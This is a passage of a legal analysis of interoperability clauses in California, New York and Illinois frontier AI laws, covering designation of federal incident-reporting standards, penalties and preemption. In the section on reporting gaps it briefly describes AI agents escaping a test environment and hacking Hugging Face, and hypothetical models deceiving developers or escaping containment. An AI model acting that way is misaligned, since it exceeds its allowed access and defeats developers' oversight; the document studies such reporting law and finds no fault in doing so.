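| CIRCIA rule | Final version under White House review in November | Substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours | None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
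| White House Accord | Signed; first deadlines on December 31 | None to the government | External auditor; no date for finishing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Great American AI Act | June discussion draft; overtaken by the FRONTIER Act | Frameworks must cover the response to incidents | Sponsors promised auditing standards | See FRONTIER Act | See FRONTIER Act | See FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23; expires January 3 unless enacted | Four kinds of incident within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Yearly; further assessments of the largest developers at least every six months | Probably passes | Probably passes | Uncertain: gaps in audits |
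| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September; no published text | Needed in addition to the reported duty of care | Responsibility for safety tests in dispute | Fails without incident reporting | Fails without incident reporting | Fails without incident reporting and audits |

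## How a state designates a federal standard and withdraws it

California and New York can designate a federal standard only by adopting a regulation, which takes at least two or three months. Illinois designates one by listing it on a website, which could take an afternoon. These procedures also affect how fast each state can react if the federal government later weakens the standard. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have designated one.

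### Adopting a regulation in California and New York

A regulation is a rule with the force of law that an agency makes under a power the legislature gave it. The interoperability clauses give that power to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and to DIGIT, the office that administers New York's RAISE Act. Both states normally require an agency to publish a proposed regulation before adopting it.

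Two guides from state offices, the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* and CDII's *The Rulemaking Process* (2024), describe the steps that Cal OES would have to take:

1. Publish a notice in the California Regulatory Notice Register, and post the proposed text and the reasons for it online.
2. Accept written comments for at least 45 days.
3. Give the public another chance to comment if it changes the meaning of the text.
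4. Send the file to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), which reviews other agencies' regulations, within a year of the notice.
5. Wait up to 30 working days for OAL to approve or reject the regulation.

The comment period and a full review together take about three months, not counting the time Cal OES needs to draft the proposal and consider the comments.

OAL reviews a regulation's substance as well as its paperwork. A chart from California's Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, which has to follow the same procedure, lists six tests: authority, reference, consistency, clarity, non-duplication and necessity. Consistency matters most here, because a regulation can't conflict with the statute that authorizes it. If Cal OES designated a federal rule with a 60-day reporting deadline, OAL could reject the regulation as inconsistent with SB 53. A designation of "current federal AI guidance" that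 named no document would probably fail the clarity test.

The New York State Senate's *Rule making procedure* (2020) requires a longer comment period of at least 60 days. If DIGIT then revised the proposal substantially, it would have to accept comments for another 45 days. It would also have to publish an assessment of the comments and explain why it rejected any significant alternatives. The secretary of state can refuse to file a regulation if the agency skipped these steps, but does not judge whether a federal standard is good enough. The process would therefore take at least about two months, or three and a half with one substantial revision.

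New York lets an agency skip some of the analysis for a rule if nobody is likely to object to it. If anyone does object, the agency must withdraw the proposal and start again. AI companies and safety groups disagree about how strict federal rules should be, so this shortcut would probably not save DIGIT any time.

Both states also have emergency procedures. In California, an agency gives five working days' notice before it submits an emergency regulation to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), which then accepts comments for five days, according to OAL's *Notice of Proposed Emergency Action* (2020). A New York agency can adopt a rule at once if it finds that public health, safety or general welfare requires it, but the rule normally expires after 90 days. An emergency designation would be hard to justify in either state, because developers can keep reporting to the state while they wait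 for a designation.

### Listing a standard in Illinois

Under § 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security "shall designate on its website" a declaration process and one or more qualifying federal standards. The agency must consult the Attorney General first. The section does not mention a comment period, a statement of reasons or a review by another office.

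| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of designation | Regulation | Regulation | Website listing |
| Public comment | At least 45 days | At least 60 days | None in § 17 |
| Check by another office | OAL reviews the regulation | Secretary of state checks the procedure | Attorney General gives advice |
| Shortest ordinary time | About three months | About two months | No minimum |
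| Agency's power | May designate | May designate | Must designate |

Read literally, § 17 would allow a listing that consisted only of the words "FRONTIER Act". Developers would not know which version of the federal law the agency meant, when they could start relying on it, or whether it replaced the whole Illinois act or only the matching duties. If someone sued, the court would have no explanation of why the agency considered the federal audits equivalent to the state's.

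The agency could avoid these problems by publishing a draft, inviting comments and then posting a dated decision with reasons. It might have to do so, because Illinois's general administrative procedure act requires notice and comment for agency rules, and an opponent could argue that a designation is a rule because it changes the duties of every developer that uses it. The agency could reasonably answer that the legislature told it to use a website, but § 17 does not exempt the agency from that act.

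### What "may" and "shall" require

The California and New York agencies "may" designate a federal standard, so they can decline to do so even if it meets every condition. DIGIT, for example, could decline because it prefers to keep receiving reports on its own form.

Illinois's "shall" is best read as requiring the agency to list a standard only once one qualifies, even though the word sounds stricter. The agency cannot list a qualifying standard when none exists, and listing an unsuitable one would violate the conditions in the same sentence of the law. Thompson Coburn similarly describes the clause as taking effect if the federal government enacts equivalent requirements.

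The declaration process does not depend on a federal standard, so the agency could publish it when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers could not use it yet, but they could see what they would have to file.

If several federal standards qualified, Illinois might not have to list them all. The statute requires the state agency to designate "one or more", although Morrison Foerster writes that it must designate "any" federal laws that qualify. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and a federal agency also published voluntary guidance that met every condition, Illinois could apparently list only the Act, even if some developers preferred the guidance.

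#### Asking for a designation, or challenging a refusal

California's Government Code lets any interested person, including a developer, petition an agency to adopt a regulation. Within 30 days, the agency must either refuse in writing with reasons or schedule a hearing. A developer could attach its own comparison of the federal and state rules to its petition.

If Cal OES refused, a court would be unlikely to order it to designate the standard, because the statute leaves the choice to the agency. The developer would have a better chance if the refusal rested on a legal mistake. For example, Cal OES might refuse because the federal rule didn't require reports to California, although the clause expressly allows a federal standard to omit that requirement.

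New York's administrative procedure law provides for declaratory rulings by agencies and judicial review of rules, according to the contents page in Public.Law's *Rule Making*. Judicial review of rules is more useful to an opponent of a designation than to a developer that wants one, because if an agency refuses to designate a standard, there is no rule to review. The developer would probably have to use Article 78, the state's general procedure for challenging agency decisions, and show that the refusal was arbitrary.

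DIGIT could make designation easier by creating an application process. The RAISE Act lets it write whatever rules it needs to implement the act, while SB 53 gives Cal OES no such general power, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

A developer's case would be strongest in Illinois, where designation is mandatory. Courts can order officials to perform a duty that leaves them no choice, but they are more reluctant to intervene when the duty requires judgement, such as deciding what is "substantially equivalent". So a developer could probably force the agency to consider a new federal law, but not to approve it. The developer would have to sue under the general law on government agencies, because the Illinois act creates no private right of action.

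### Withdrawing a designation

California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions. This requires repealing a regulation, and the procedural statutes published by Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate apply the ordinary notice rules to repeals too. A withdrawal can therefore take as long as a designation.

An emergency is easier to show in this case. If a federal agency stopped requiring developers to report that a model had deceived them, waiting two months could leave both governments unaware of a serious danger. DIGIT could suspend the designation for 90 days, extend the suspension by up to 60 days at a time, and take comments on a permanent repeal in the meantime. California can also act quickly. According to *What is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)?* by the California Office of Administrative Law (OAL), an agency can skip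 the five days' notice if an emergency poses such immediate, serious harm that waiting for comments would be against the public interest. OAL still has to review the regulation.

Illinois's § 17 does not mention revocation. If a federal standard stops meeting the conditions, the agency "shall issue updated guidance documents on its website". The agency could do that in a day, but the legal effect is less clear. In California and New York, deemed compliance ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the agency revokes the designation. The equivalent Illinois clause mentions only the developer's withdrawal, so a developer could argue that it may keep using a federal standard after the agency has removed it from the website.

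A declaration should stop counting once the agency removes the federal standard it relies on, because deemed compliance depends on meeting a "designated" standard. The agency could prevent disputes about this by stating in its declaration process that a declaration lapses when the standard leaves the list.

### If the federal deadline changes from 72 hours to 15 days

Suppose all three states designate a federal rule with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the federal agency later extends the deadline to 15 days. California has no reason to withdraw its designation, because its own deadline is also 15 days. New York and Illinois have a reason to withdraw theirs, because the federal deadline is now five times as long as their own 72-hour deadlines. Until they act, it is unclear whether their designations refer to the original federal rule or the amended one.

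#### The case for the original version

New York law favours the original version. The state's Executive Law requires a regulation that includes federal rules in its text to identify them precisely, with dates and editions where they apply. A later amendment has no effect until the state agency adopts and files it, according to Justia's *Filing and Publication of Codes, Rules and Regulations* (2025). For example, New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Incorporation by reference* shows one state regulation using part of the federal code "revised as of October 1, 2011". A designation written in the same way would still refer to the 72-hour rule.

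California has a similar requirement. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 1 § 20*, a regulation that incorporates another document must give that document's title and date, unless the law authorizing the regulation requires the agency to apply later amendments too. SB 53 does not require agencies to apply later amendments.

Designating a federal standard is very close to incorporating it, because designation gives the federal text legal force in the state. A developer that has filed a declaration violates state law if it fails to meet the designated standard. California defines incorporation, in the text published by PolicyRisk, as making the provisions of another document part of a regulation, so an agency could still object that a designation only names the federal rule.

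#### The case for the amended version

The duty to revoke is the best argument that a designation covers the federal standard as amended. A fixed text would rarely stop meeting the conditions, so the duty makes more sense if the legislatures expected designations to follow federal law as it changes.

The duty to revoke would still have some use even if the text were fixed, because a state might shorten its own deadline or the federal government might close the office that receives the reports. New York's filing rule is also more explicit than anything implied by that duty, so the original version of the standard is more likely to count there. The same is probably true in California.

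In Illinois, whether a designation covers later changes to the federal standard would depend on what the agency put on its website. The Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation by Reference* contains a rule that adopts federal regulations as of a specified date and excludes "any later amendments or editions". A similar sentence in the website listing would make clear that the designation excludes later changes.

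#### What the developer should do in the meantime

Suppose the longer federal deadline takes effect on March 1, 2028, and a developer that relies on the federal rule in New York learns of an incident on March 5. If DIGIT proposes to revoke the designation on March 15, it cannot finish before May 14 under the ordinary procedure.

| Version of the federal rule that counts | Report due | If the developer reports on March 15 |
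|---|---|---|
| Original, 72 hours | March 8 | Violates New York law |
| Amended, 15 days | March 20 | Complies with New York law |

The developer should report by March 8, which satisfies both versions. If it waited until March 15, it would meet its federal duty but might have to pay a penalty in New York. The state would also learn of the incident a week later, because developers send DIGIT a copy of each report when they send it to the federal government.

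A dated designation protects the state from a weaker federal rule, but the state has to update it more often. If the federal agency dropped one minor question from its reporting form, developers might have to keep answering it for New York until DIGIT adopted the new version, at least two months later. Advance notice of federal changes would help. The FRONTIER Act requires 180 days before a higher computing threshold takes effect, which would probably be enough for California and New York to finish an ordinary repeal.

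### The constitutional objection

A designation that follows federal amendments also raises a constitutional problem, because a state legislature cannot simply hand its lawmaking power to another government. If New York's reporting deadline changed whenever a federal agency changed its own, federal officials would in effect be writing part of New York's law.

Article III, § 16 of New York's constitution sets a more specific limit by prohibiting the Legislature from passing an act that incorporates existing law by reference. The provision dates from 1874, and a court explained in 1876 that it was meant to stop legislators from approving clauses they did not know about.

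The RAISE Act avoids the most direct form of this problem because it does not name a federal standard. DIGIT chooses the standard instead, and the state's Attorney General has concluded that § 16 does not apply to agencies. In an opinion published by Cetient and addressed to David Axelrod, the state's health commissioner, the Attorney General reasoned that an agency's staff can study a federal text before the agency adopts it, and that notice and comment would expose any hidden consequences. The opinion does not bind the courts, but its reasoning applies well to DIGIT.

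The opinion does not discuss future federal amendments, and its reasoning applies less well to them. DIGIT's staff cannot study a change that the federal government has not yet written, and New Yorkers cannot comment on it. If DIGIT approved a 72-hour rule and the federal agency later changed it to a 15-day rule, it would be hard to argue that the state had chosen the longer deadline.

The state could reply that it still keeps control, because the Legislature set the conditions that every federal standard must meet and DIGIT must revoke a designation when a standard stops meeting them. These safeguards help, but they take effect only after the federal standard changes. Designating a dated version of the standard is a stronger answer, because a state agency will then have approved every word that developers can rely on.

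The objection about future amendments applies more strongly to Illinois, because its website listing might not give a date and its clause can replace more duties than California's or New York's. But a state agency would still have examined the federal standard at least once.

### Where the states stand in December 2026

Searches found no designation or proposed designation in any of the three states, and no declaration process in Illinois. The searches did not cover California's Regulatory Notice Register or New York's State Register, where a proposal would first appear. A proposal would be surprising, since no current federal standard seems to qualify.

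California has had the power to designate a standard since January 1, 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but does not mention federal standards or declarations.

New York has concentrated on registration. In September, Governor Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act, making him DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). DIGIT opened its RAISE Portal on November 10 so that large frontier developers could register by January 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). DIGIT's power to designate a federal standard begins when the act takes effect on January 1. If it published a proposed regulation in the first week of January,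 it could adopt it in early March at the earliest.

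## How a developer uses a designated standard, and what it risks

A developer switches to a designated federal standard by filing a declaration, which none of the statutes requires the state agency to approve. Reporting becomes simpler, but breaching the federal standard then also violates state law. Switching is usually not worthwhile in California and New York, where the ordinary incident report takes little work, but it could be in Illinois, where a federal audit might replace the state's.

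### From declaration to exit

A developer that wants to use a federal standard would take these steps:

1. Confirm that the state has designated the standard, and check which version and which parts the designation covers.
2. File a declaration with each state separately. In California it goes to Cal OES, in New York to DIGIT, and in Illinois to the Emergency Management Agency.
3. Report incidents as the federal standard requires, following its deadline and using its form.
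4. Send New York a copy of each report at the same time as the federal government.
5. To leave, notify each state that it is revoking the declaration.

A declaration has no effect outside the state that receives it. A developer that has declared only in California must still send New York and Illinois a report within 72 hours. The Illinois report must go to both the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General.

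In the text published by Counsel Stack and in the other two laws, deemed compliance begins only "after" a developer has declared its intent. A developer that misses New York's deadline on Thursday therefore cannot repair the violation by declaring on Friday. A developer could probably declare on Wednesday, in the middle of an incident, to gain a slightly longer federal deadline, though this is less clear. The California and New York statutes set no waiting period, but the regulation designating the standard could rule this out.

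New York's duty to send copies is the main difference between the states. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, the developer must send the state copies of its federal reports "concurrently" with the originals. A developer that reports to the federal agency on Monday and copies New York on Tuesday is late, even though New York's ordinary 72-hour deadline has not passed.

The duty covers reports "required by such federal standards". If the standard is voluntary guidance, the sensible reading is that the duty covers any report the guidance calls for. Otherwise, a developer using voluntary guidance could tell New York nothing.

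A developer can stop relying on a designated standard at any time, without giving a reason, and the state's ordinary deadlines then apply again. Stopping does not excuse an earlier breach or release the developer from a federal rule that binds it anyway. In California and New York, deemed compliance also ends if the agency revokes the designation.

The three clauses share a drafting flaw. Deemed compliance lasts "until" the developer revokes its declaration, but the separate provision that makes a breach of the federal standard a state violation has no end date. Under a literal reading, a developer that revoked its declaration would still be liable under state law for breaching the federal standard, even though it was no longer deemed compliant. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would make revocation pointless.

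### How voluntary guidance becomes enforceable

Suppose CAISI publishes guidance advising developers to report incidents within 48 hours. A developer that ignores it breaks no law. If California designates the guidance, nothing changes for developers that continue to report to Cal OES. But if a developer declares that it will follow the guidance and then takes 60 hours to report an incident, it violates California law. CAISI could do nothing about the delay, but the state's Attorney General might be able to seek a penalty.

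Federal agencies may not expect a state to enforce their guidance. Guidance often mixes firm deadlines with looser advice, such as a suggestion that companies "consider" asking an outside expert to investigate. The state clauses apply when a developer fails to meet the designated document's standards or comply with its requirements. A suggestion to consider something is hardly a standard, but a sentence about what developers "should" do could be one. A state could prevent disputes over this by listing the paragraphs it designates.

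The violation provision also reaches beyond incident reporting. If California designated the whole FRONTIER Act, including its audit rules, a developer that made the declaration and then skipped its federal audit would, on a literal reading, violate California law. But California itself requires no audit, and the declaration would have relieved the developer only of its duties to report incidents. Cal OES could avoid this result by designating only the federal provisions on incident reporting.

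Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois clause a "safe-harbor provision", and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls New York's "federal reciprocity". Both terms make the clauses sound gentler than they are. A safe harbour normally protects companies that meet its conditions and leaves others no worse off. Under these clauses, a developer that declares it will comply with the federal standard and then breaches it can be worse off than one that never declared.

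### A report at hour 60

Suppose California and New York have designated a federal rule that requires a report within 48 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois has not designated the rule because the rule does not require audits. A large frontier developer has filed declarations in California and New York.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, the developer learns enough to believe that it lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result. The danger has passed, so no 24-hour notice is due. The federal deadline is 9 a.m. on Wednesday, but the developer is still investigating and misses it. It reports to the federal agency, New York and Illinois at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, after 60 hours.

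| Authority | Ordinary deadline | Result with declarations in California and New York | Result without declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | 48 hours | Breach | Breach if the rule is binding |
| California | 15 days | Violation | Complies if it also reports to Cal OES within 15 days |
| New York | 72 hours | Violation | Complies |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Complies | Complies |

The developer has violated California and New York law by filing its federal report late, even though neither state's ordinary deadline has passed. Its copy to New York was on time because it sent the copy and the federal report together. Illinois never designated the federal rule, so only its own 72-hour deadline matters there.

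Telling the states early would not have prevented the violations. If the developer had reported to Cal OES at hour 10 and to the federal agency at hour 60, it would still have breached the standard it had promised to meet. But the early report would be a good argument for a small penalty, because the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

After missing the federal deadline, the developer should still report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. California law deems the developer compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so after reporting late, it may still have its ordinary duty to report to the state. If it never reports to Cal OES, the Attorney General could allege a second violation. In New York, the copy sent at hour 60 probably satisfies the ordinary duty too, as long as it contains the information New York requires.

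If the developer had realised at hour 40 that its federal report would be late, it might have avoided state liability by revoking both declarations before the deadline and returning to the ordinary state deadlines. The statutes do not require notice. The developer would still have breached a binding federal rule, and the states could argue that the violation provision still applied because it has no end date. If the federal standard were voluntary guidance, revoking at hour 40 might avoid liability altogether.

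### Whether the states could collect a penalty

A violation of the act does not automatically lead to a penalty. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lists the specific failures for which a large frontier developer is liable, including a failure "to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13". The late federal report can be penalized only if it counts as that failure, because it does not resemble any of the others on the list.

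The Attorney General could argue that the penalty section covers a missed federal reporting deadline, because the interoperability clause is part of § 22757.13. On that reading, once a developer has declared that it will follow the federal standard, the report required by § 22757.13 would be the federal one, due at the federal deadline. The developer could answer that the section's own deadline is 15 days. It could add that the clause describes a federal breach as a violation of the "chapter", and that the penalty section does not cover every violation of the chapter.

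The Attorney General's argument seems better, because the violation provision would have little effect without a penalty. But courts sometimes read penalties narrowly, so the result is uncertain. The same argument is available in New York, where *Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) also covers a failure to report as required by § 1422, which contains the state's interoperability clause.

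Illinois is different because its drafters moved the interoperability clause out of the incident-reporting section (§ 15) and into § 17. The penalty section in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill covers a failure to report "as required by Section 15". If Illinois had also designated the 48-hour rule, a report at hour 60 would violate the act, but the developer would probably owe no penalty because it would have met the 72-hour deadline in § 15. A report at hour 80 would miss both deadlines, so the penalty would apply.

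The table gives the likely results for a large frontier developer that has filed a declaration in each state.

| Failure | Penalty in California? | Penalty in New York? | Penalty in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the federal reporting deadline but not the state's | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Misses both deadlines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports to the federal agency on time but sends the state no copy | No duty to send one | Yes | No duty to send one |
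| Skips an audit that the designated federal law requires | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if it has no Illinois audit either |

The missing copy is the easiest case because New York's penalty section covers failure to transmit a document the act requires, and the copy is one. A developer could therefore meet every federal requirement and still owe New York a penalty for failing to copy one email address.

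In the hour-60 example, California and New York could each seek up to $1 million for the same late report, or up to $3 million in New York if the developer had violated the act before. The penalty for a 12-hour delay that caused no further harm should be much smaller. If the federal rule is binding, the developer could face a federal penalty as well as the state ones, unless federal law prevents the states from enforcing the same rule.

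Proving the delay could also be difficult. The 48 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and the best evidence of when that happened is in the developer's own messages and logs. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident. A federal standard could fill that gap by requiring developers to preserve their logs, and a developer that had declared would then owe that duty under state law too.

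#### Frontier developers that are not large

If a start-up with $20 million in revenue had filed the report at hour 60, it would have violated California and New York law but would owe no penalty under either state's penalty section, because it is not a large frontier developer.

The state might have other remedies. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", and New York's Executive Law already lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, though one late report would not count as repeated violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows suits over unlawful business practices. A court might hesitate to use such general laws to punish a company that the legislature left out of the specific penalty section.

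Employees can also expose a breach. California protects all employees who report one, not just safety staff, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. The analysis also notes that companies have an incentive to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that employees do not report it again. That incentive is stronger when a company reports to a federal agency instead of Cal OES, because an engineer who learns that Cal OES received nothing might reasonably conclude that the company had hidden the incident.

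### Whether a declaration is worth filing

In California and New York, a declaration saves very little work. The state report has only four short items, and large developers already use Cal OES's portal for their internal-use summaries.

In the hour-60 example, the developer reported to the federal agency, DIGIT and the two Illinois recipients. Without the two declarations, it would also have had to report to Cal OES. The declarations therefore saved the developer one short form in California and let it reuse its federal report in New York.

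Filing one federal report also reduces the risk that a company will write several accounts of an incident while the facts are still changing. Those accounts may contradict each other, and a prosecutor could use the differences against the company. If the company sends nothing to California, one fewer government system holds sensitive details about its security. But a careful company can avoid contradictions by attaching the same description to every state form, and it still has to send reports to New York.

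Whether the declaration gives a developer more time depends on the federal deadline. If the federal rule is binding and stricter than state law, the developer has to meet it anyway, so declaring removes a form but adds state liability. If the federal rule is slightly looser, the developer gains time. New York might accept a 96-hour federal deadline as substantially equivalent to its own, which would give a developer that declared an extra day. Developers therefore have the most reason to declare under the weakest standards a state will accept, so agencies have reason to be cautious about close cases.

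Many companies may never use the extra time. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. A company that prepares every incident report within 48 hours can send it to all the authorities at once. It would gain nothing from a 96-hour deadline, and a declaration under the 48-hour rule would only make the consequences of an occasional delay worse.

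#### The larger saving in Illinois

A declaration in Illinois could spare a large frontier developer a second audit every year, while a declaration in California or New York saves work only if an incident happens.

A second audit would be expensive and take a lot of staff time. The developer would also have to publish a second report, which might conflict with the first, and keep the unredacted version for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

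A declaration could save a developer less than the cost of a whole audit. If the federal and Illinois audits examine much the same things, one firm could carry out both and reuse most of the work, so the declaration would save only an additional report and some checking. It saves the most if the two audits have different schedules or require different auditors.

A developer should not rely on a declaration to excuse it from its other Illinois duties. If it stopped publishing transparency reports there and a court then adopted the narrow reading of the clause, it could owe up to $1 million for the first missing report.

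A large frontier developer would often be wise to declare in Illinois and continue to use the ordinary reports in California and New York. Smaller frontier developers have less reason to declare anywhere, since Illinois does not require them to be audited.

### What the states would stop seeing

California and Illinois do not require copies of federal reports, so a developer that declares in those states that it will follow a designated federal standard could have a serious incident without telling either state. This would also weaken the states' annual reports. California's report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed" since the previous report. If developers had ten incidents in a year and reported six of them only to the federal government, the annual report would cover four. The Legislature might mistake this change in where companies report for an improvement in the safety of frontier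 AI.

Because the laws cover so few companies, a single declaration could have a large effect. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The number is almost certainly higher now, but even with ten developers reporting similar numbers of incidents, one declaration would remove about a tenth of the incident information California receives.

The loss would not often prevent an emergency response. LawAI notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after an incident. The reports are more useful for enforcing other duties. If a company promises in its framework to keep an experimental model off the internet, and the model gets out and injures someone, the incident report may be the first sign that the company broke its promise.

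#### New York as a source for the other states

New York should receive a report whichever route a developer takes, either directly or as a copy of the federal report. DIGIT may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include agencies in California and Illinois. Those two states may share reports with the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which more naturally means their own agencies than New York's.

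*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel for confidential reports. The idea suits New York because DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It could also fix the other states' annual reports, because Cal OES must include incidents it has reviewed, and the law does not require that the report came from the developer. The Illinois law has similar wording.

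Keeping a shared report confidential is harder. New York can exempt the report from its own public-records law, but it cannot change California's. California's exemption covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES "pursuant to this section", which may not include a copy sent by New York. If it doesn't, Cal OES would need to rely on another exemption. This should be easier in Illinois, where the General Assembly exempted "any report" of a critical safety incident submitted to the state's agency or Attorney General.

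Sharing would also miss some incidents involving unreleased models, which are Narayan's main concern. Suppose a developer that has declared in California trains and uses a model entirely in San Francisco, and the model injures someone there. The developer would report to the federal government, and California would receive no copy. New York might have no right to one either, because the model had no link to New York.

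States also cannot share reports that no law requires. Narayan describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was physically hurt, so the states' lists of reportable incidents probably would not cover it unless the agents' conduct met the strict test for deceiving their developer.

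The federal government could fill some of these gaps by sharing reports with states. The FRONTIER Act's opt-in for state Attorneys General would restore most of what California and Illinois lose. Voluntary guidance is less likely to set up this kind of sharing.

California could insist that the federal agency agree to forward reports, because Cal OES can withhold its designation until the agency does. Illinois has less room to refuse a standard that qualifies, but its agency controls the declaration process and could ask developers for copies of their reports during that process. Illinois would probably have to amend its act to make the copies compulsory, and it could borrow a sentence from New York's law to do so.

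## What happens to the clauses if federal law overrides state law

An interoperability clause is useful only while the state can enforce the duties that the clause lets developers meet through a federal standard. If Congress bars states from requiring incident reports, there will be no state report for a federal standard to replace. The two House proposals from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and the bill under negotiation in the Senate would all override state AI laws to some degree, but Congress has passed none of them. If Congress passes a safety law that doesn't mention the states, courts will have to decide which state duties still apply, and the clauses could help the states defend those duties.

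### Three kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution gives valid federal law priority over state law. It can displace state law in three ways:

- Under express preemption, Congress writes the override into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws related to airline prices, routes and services, so a state cannot cap fares.
- Under field preemption, federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. A state cannot write its own radiation-safety code for nuclear reactors, for example, even a stricter one.
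- Under conflict preemption, state law gives way because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court therefore rejected a claim under local law that Honda should have installed an airbag.

Field and conflict preemption are both forms of implied preemption, in which a court infers the override from the rest of federal law instead of finding it stated in the text.

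### The argument that the clauses protect state law

Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may act as a "safety valve" against implied preemption. The argument has four steps:

1. Congress passes an AI safety law without an express override.
2. A developer argues in court that its state duties duplicate or clash with the federal ones, and so obstruct the federal law.
3. The state replies that its clause lets the developer satisfy those duties by following the federal law.
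4. With less duplication and tension between the two, the court has less reason to find that Congress displaced the state law.

The argument is strongest when a developer could not otherwise obey both laws. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours and forbids them to tell anyone else for 30 days while investigators work. California requires its own report within 15 days, so a developer would have to break one of the laws. If California had designated the federal law, the developer could file a declaration, report only to the federal agency and comply with both.

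The same solution would fail in New York because a developer that uses a federal standard there must send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the report. The federal law in this example forbids sending that copy.

Most overlaps are less dramatic, and for these the second step of the argument is weak. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed Kansas to prosecute immigrants who had put other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms, although federal law punished similar conduct. The Court held that overlap alone does not create a conflict. A developer that must send similar reports to two governments can obey both, so a state would have a good defence even without an interoperability clause.

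The clauses also help least when Congress has deliberately chosen a looser rule. Suppose Congress gives developers 30 days to report because it concluded that hurried reports mislead officials and expose security weaknesses. A developer could argue, as Honda did, that New York's 72-hour deadline obstructs that choice. New York could not use its clause to remove the conflict, because a 30-day deadline is not substantially equivalent to one of 72 hours.

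Even when a federal law meets the clause's conditions, developers get no relief until the state designates that law. Designation takes months in California and New York, and their agencies can refuse. A developer could use a refusal to argue against the state, since a state official would be deciding whether compliance with an act of Congress was good enough. The California and New York clauses also cover only incident reporting, so they don't help those states defend their rules on safety frameworks.

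The clauses would not save the state duties if a court found that Congress had occupied the whole field of frontier AI safety, and they could not defeat an express override. Morrison Foerster limits its argument to cases without an express override, but adds that the clauses may influence whether Congress writes one. A lawmaker who mainly wants to prevent duplicate reports might decide that the states have already dealt with the problem.

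### Whether federal law displaces the state penalties

The clauses create their own preemption risk because they make breaching the designated federal standard a violation of state law. A developer could accept that the state may require incident reports but argue that only the federal government may punish a breach of federal rules.

Two Supreme Court decisions support the developer. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws sued a consultant under state law for allegedly lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get the screws onto the market. The Court rejected the claim because the FDA has its own powers to punish fraud and needs flexibility in using them. It added that policing fraud against a federal agency is not traditionally the states' job.

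The clauses more closely resemble the state law in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), which made it a state crime for some immigrants to break federal registration rules. The Court struck down that provision even though it copied a federal duty, because federal law occupied the field of registration. The Court also worried that Arizona could prosecute people even when federal officials thought doing so would frustrate federal policy.

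The state could respond by citing *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), in which a woman whose pacemaker failed sued the manufacturer under Florida law. The federal statute barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, but the Court held that Florida could still award damages for breaches of state duties that matched the federal requirements. *Garcia* also supports the state because it allowed a state prosecution that overlapped with federal law.

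The outcome may depend on whether the state duty would exist without the federal one. Florida already required manufacturers to take reasonable care, whereas the claim in *Buckman* existed only because federal law required disclosures to the FDA. Suppose New York has designated a binding 48-hour federal rule and a developer has filed a declaration:

- If the developer reports after 80 hours, it has also missed New York's own 72-hour deadline. A penalty would resemble the damages in *Lohr* and should survive.
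- If it reports after 60 hours, it has broken only the federal deadline. A penalty would look more like the claim in *Buckman*.

New York could still defend the 60-hour penalty by arguing that the developer voluntarily promised the state it would follow the federal rules. Nobody in *Buckman* or *Arizona* had made such a promise. The difference is real, but a court might not find it decisive if the federal agency had looked at the same late report and chosen to forgive it.

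Detailed federal rules about state enforcement would strengthen the developer's case. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a state Attorney General who sues over a breach of the bill's rules on outside assessments must normally notify the federal Attorney General first, and a federal suit over the same violation pauses the state's suit. A separate action under a state AI law would avoid both the notice and the pause, so a court could conclude that Congress did not intend to allow it.

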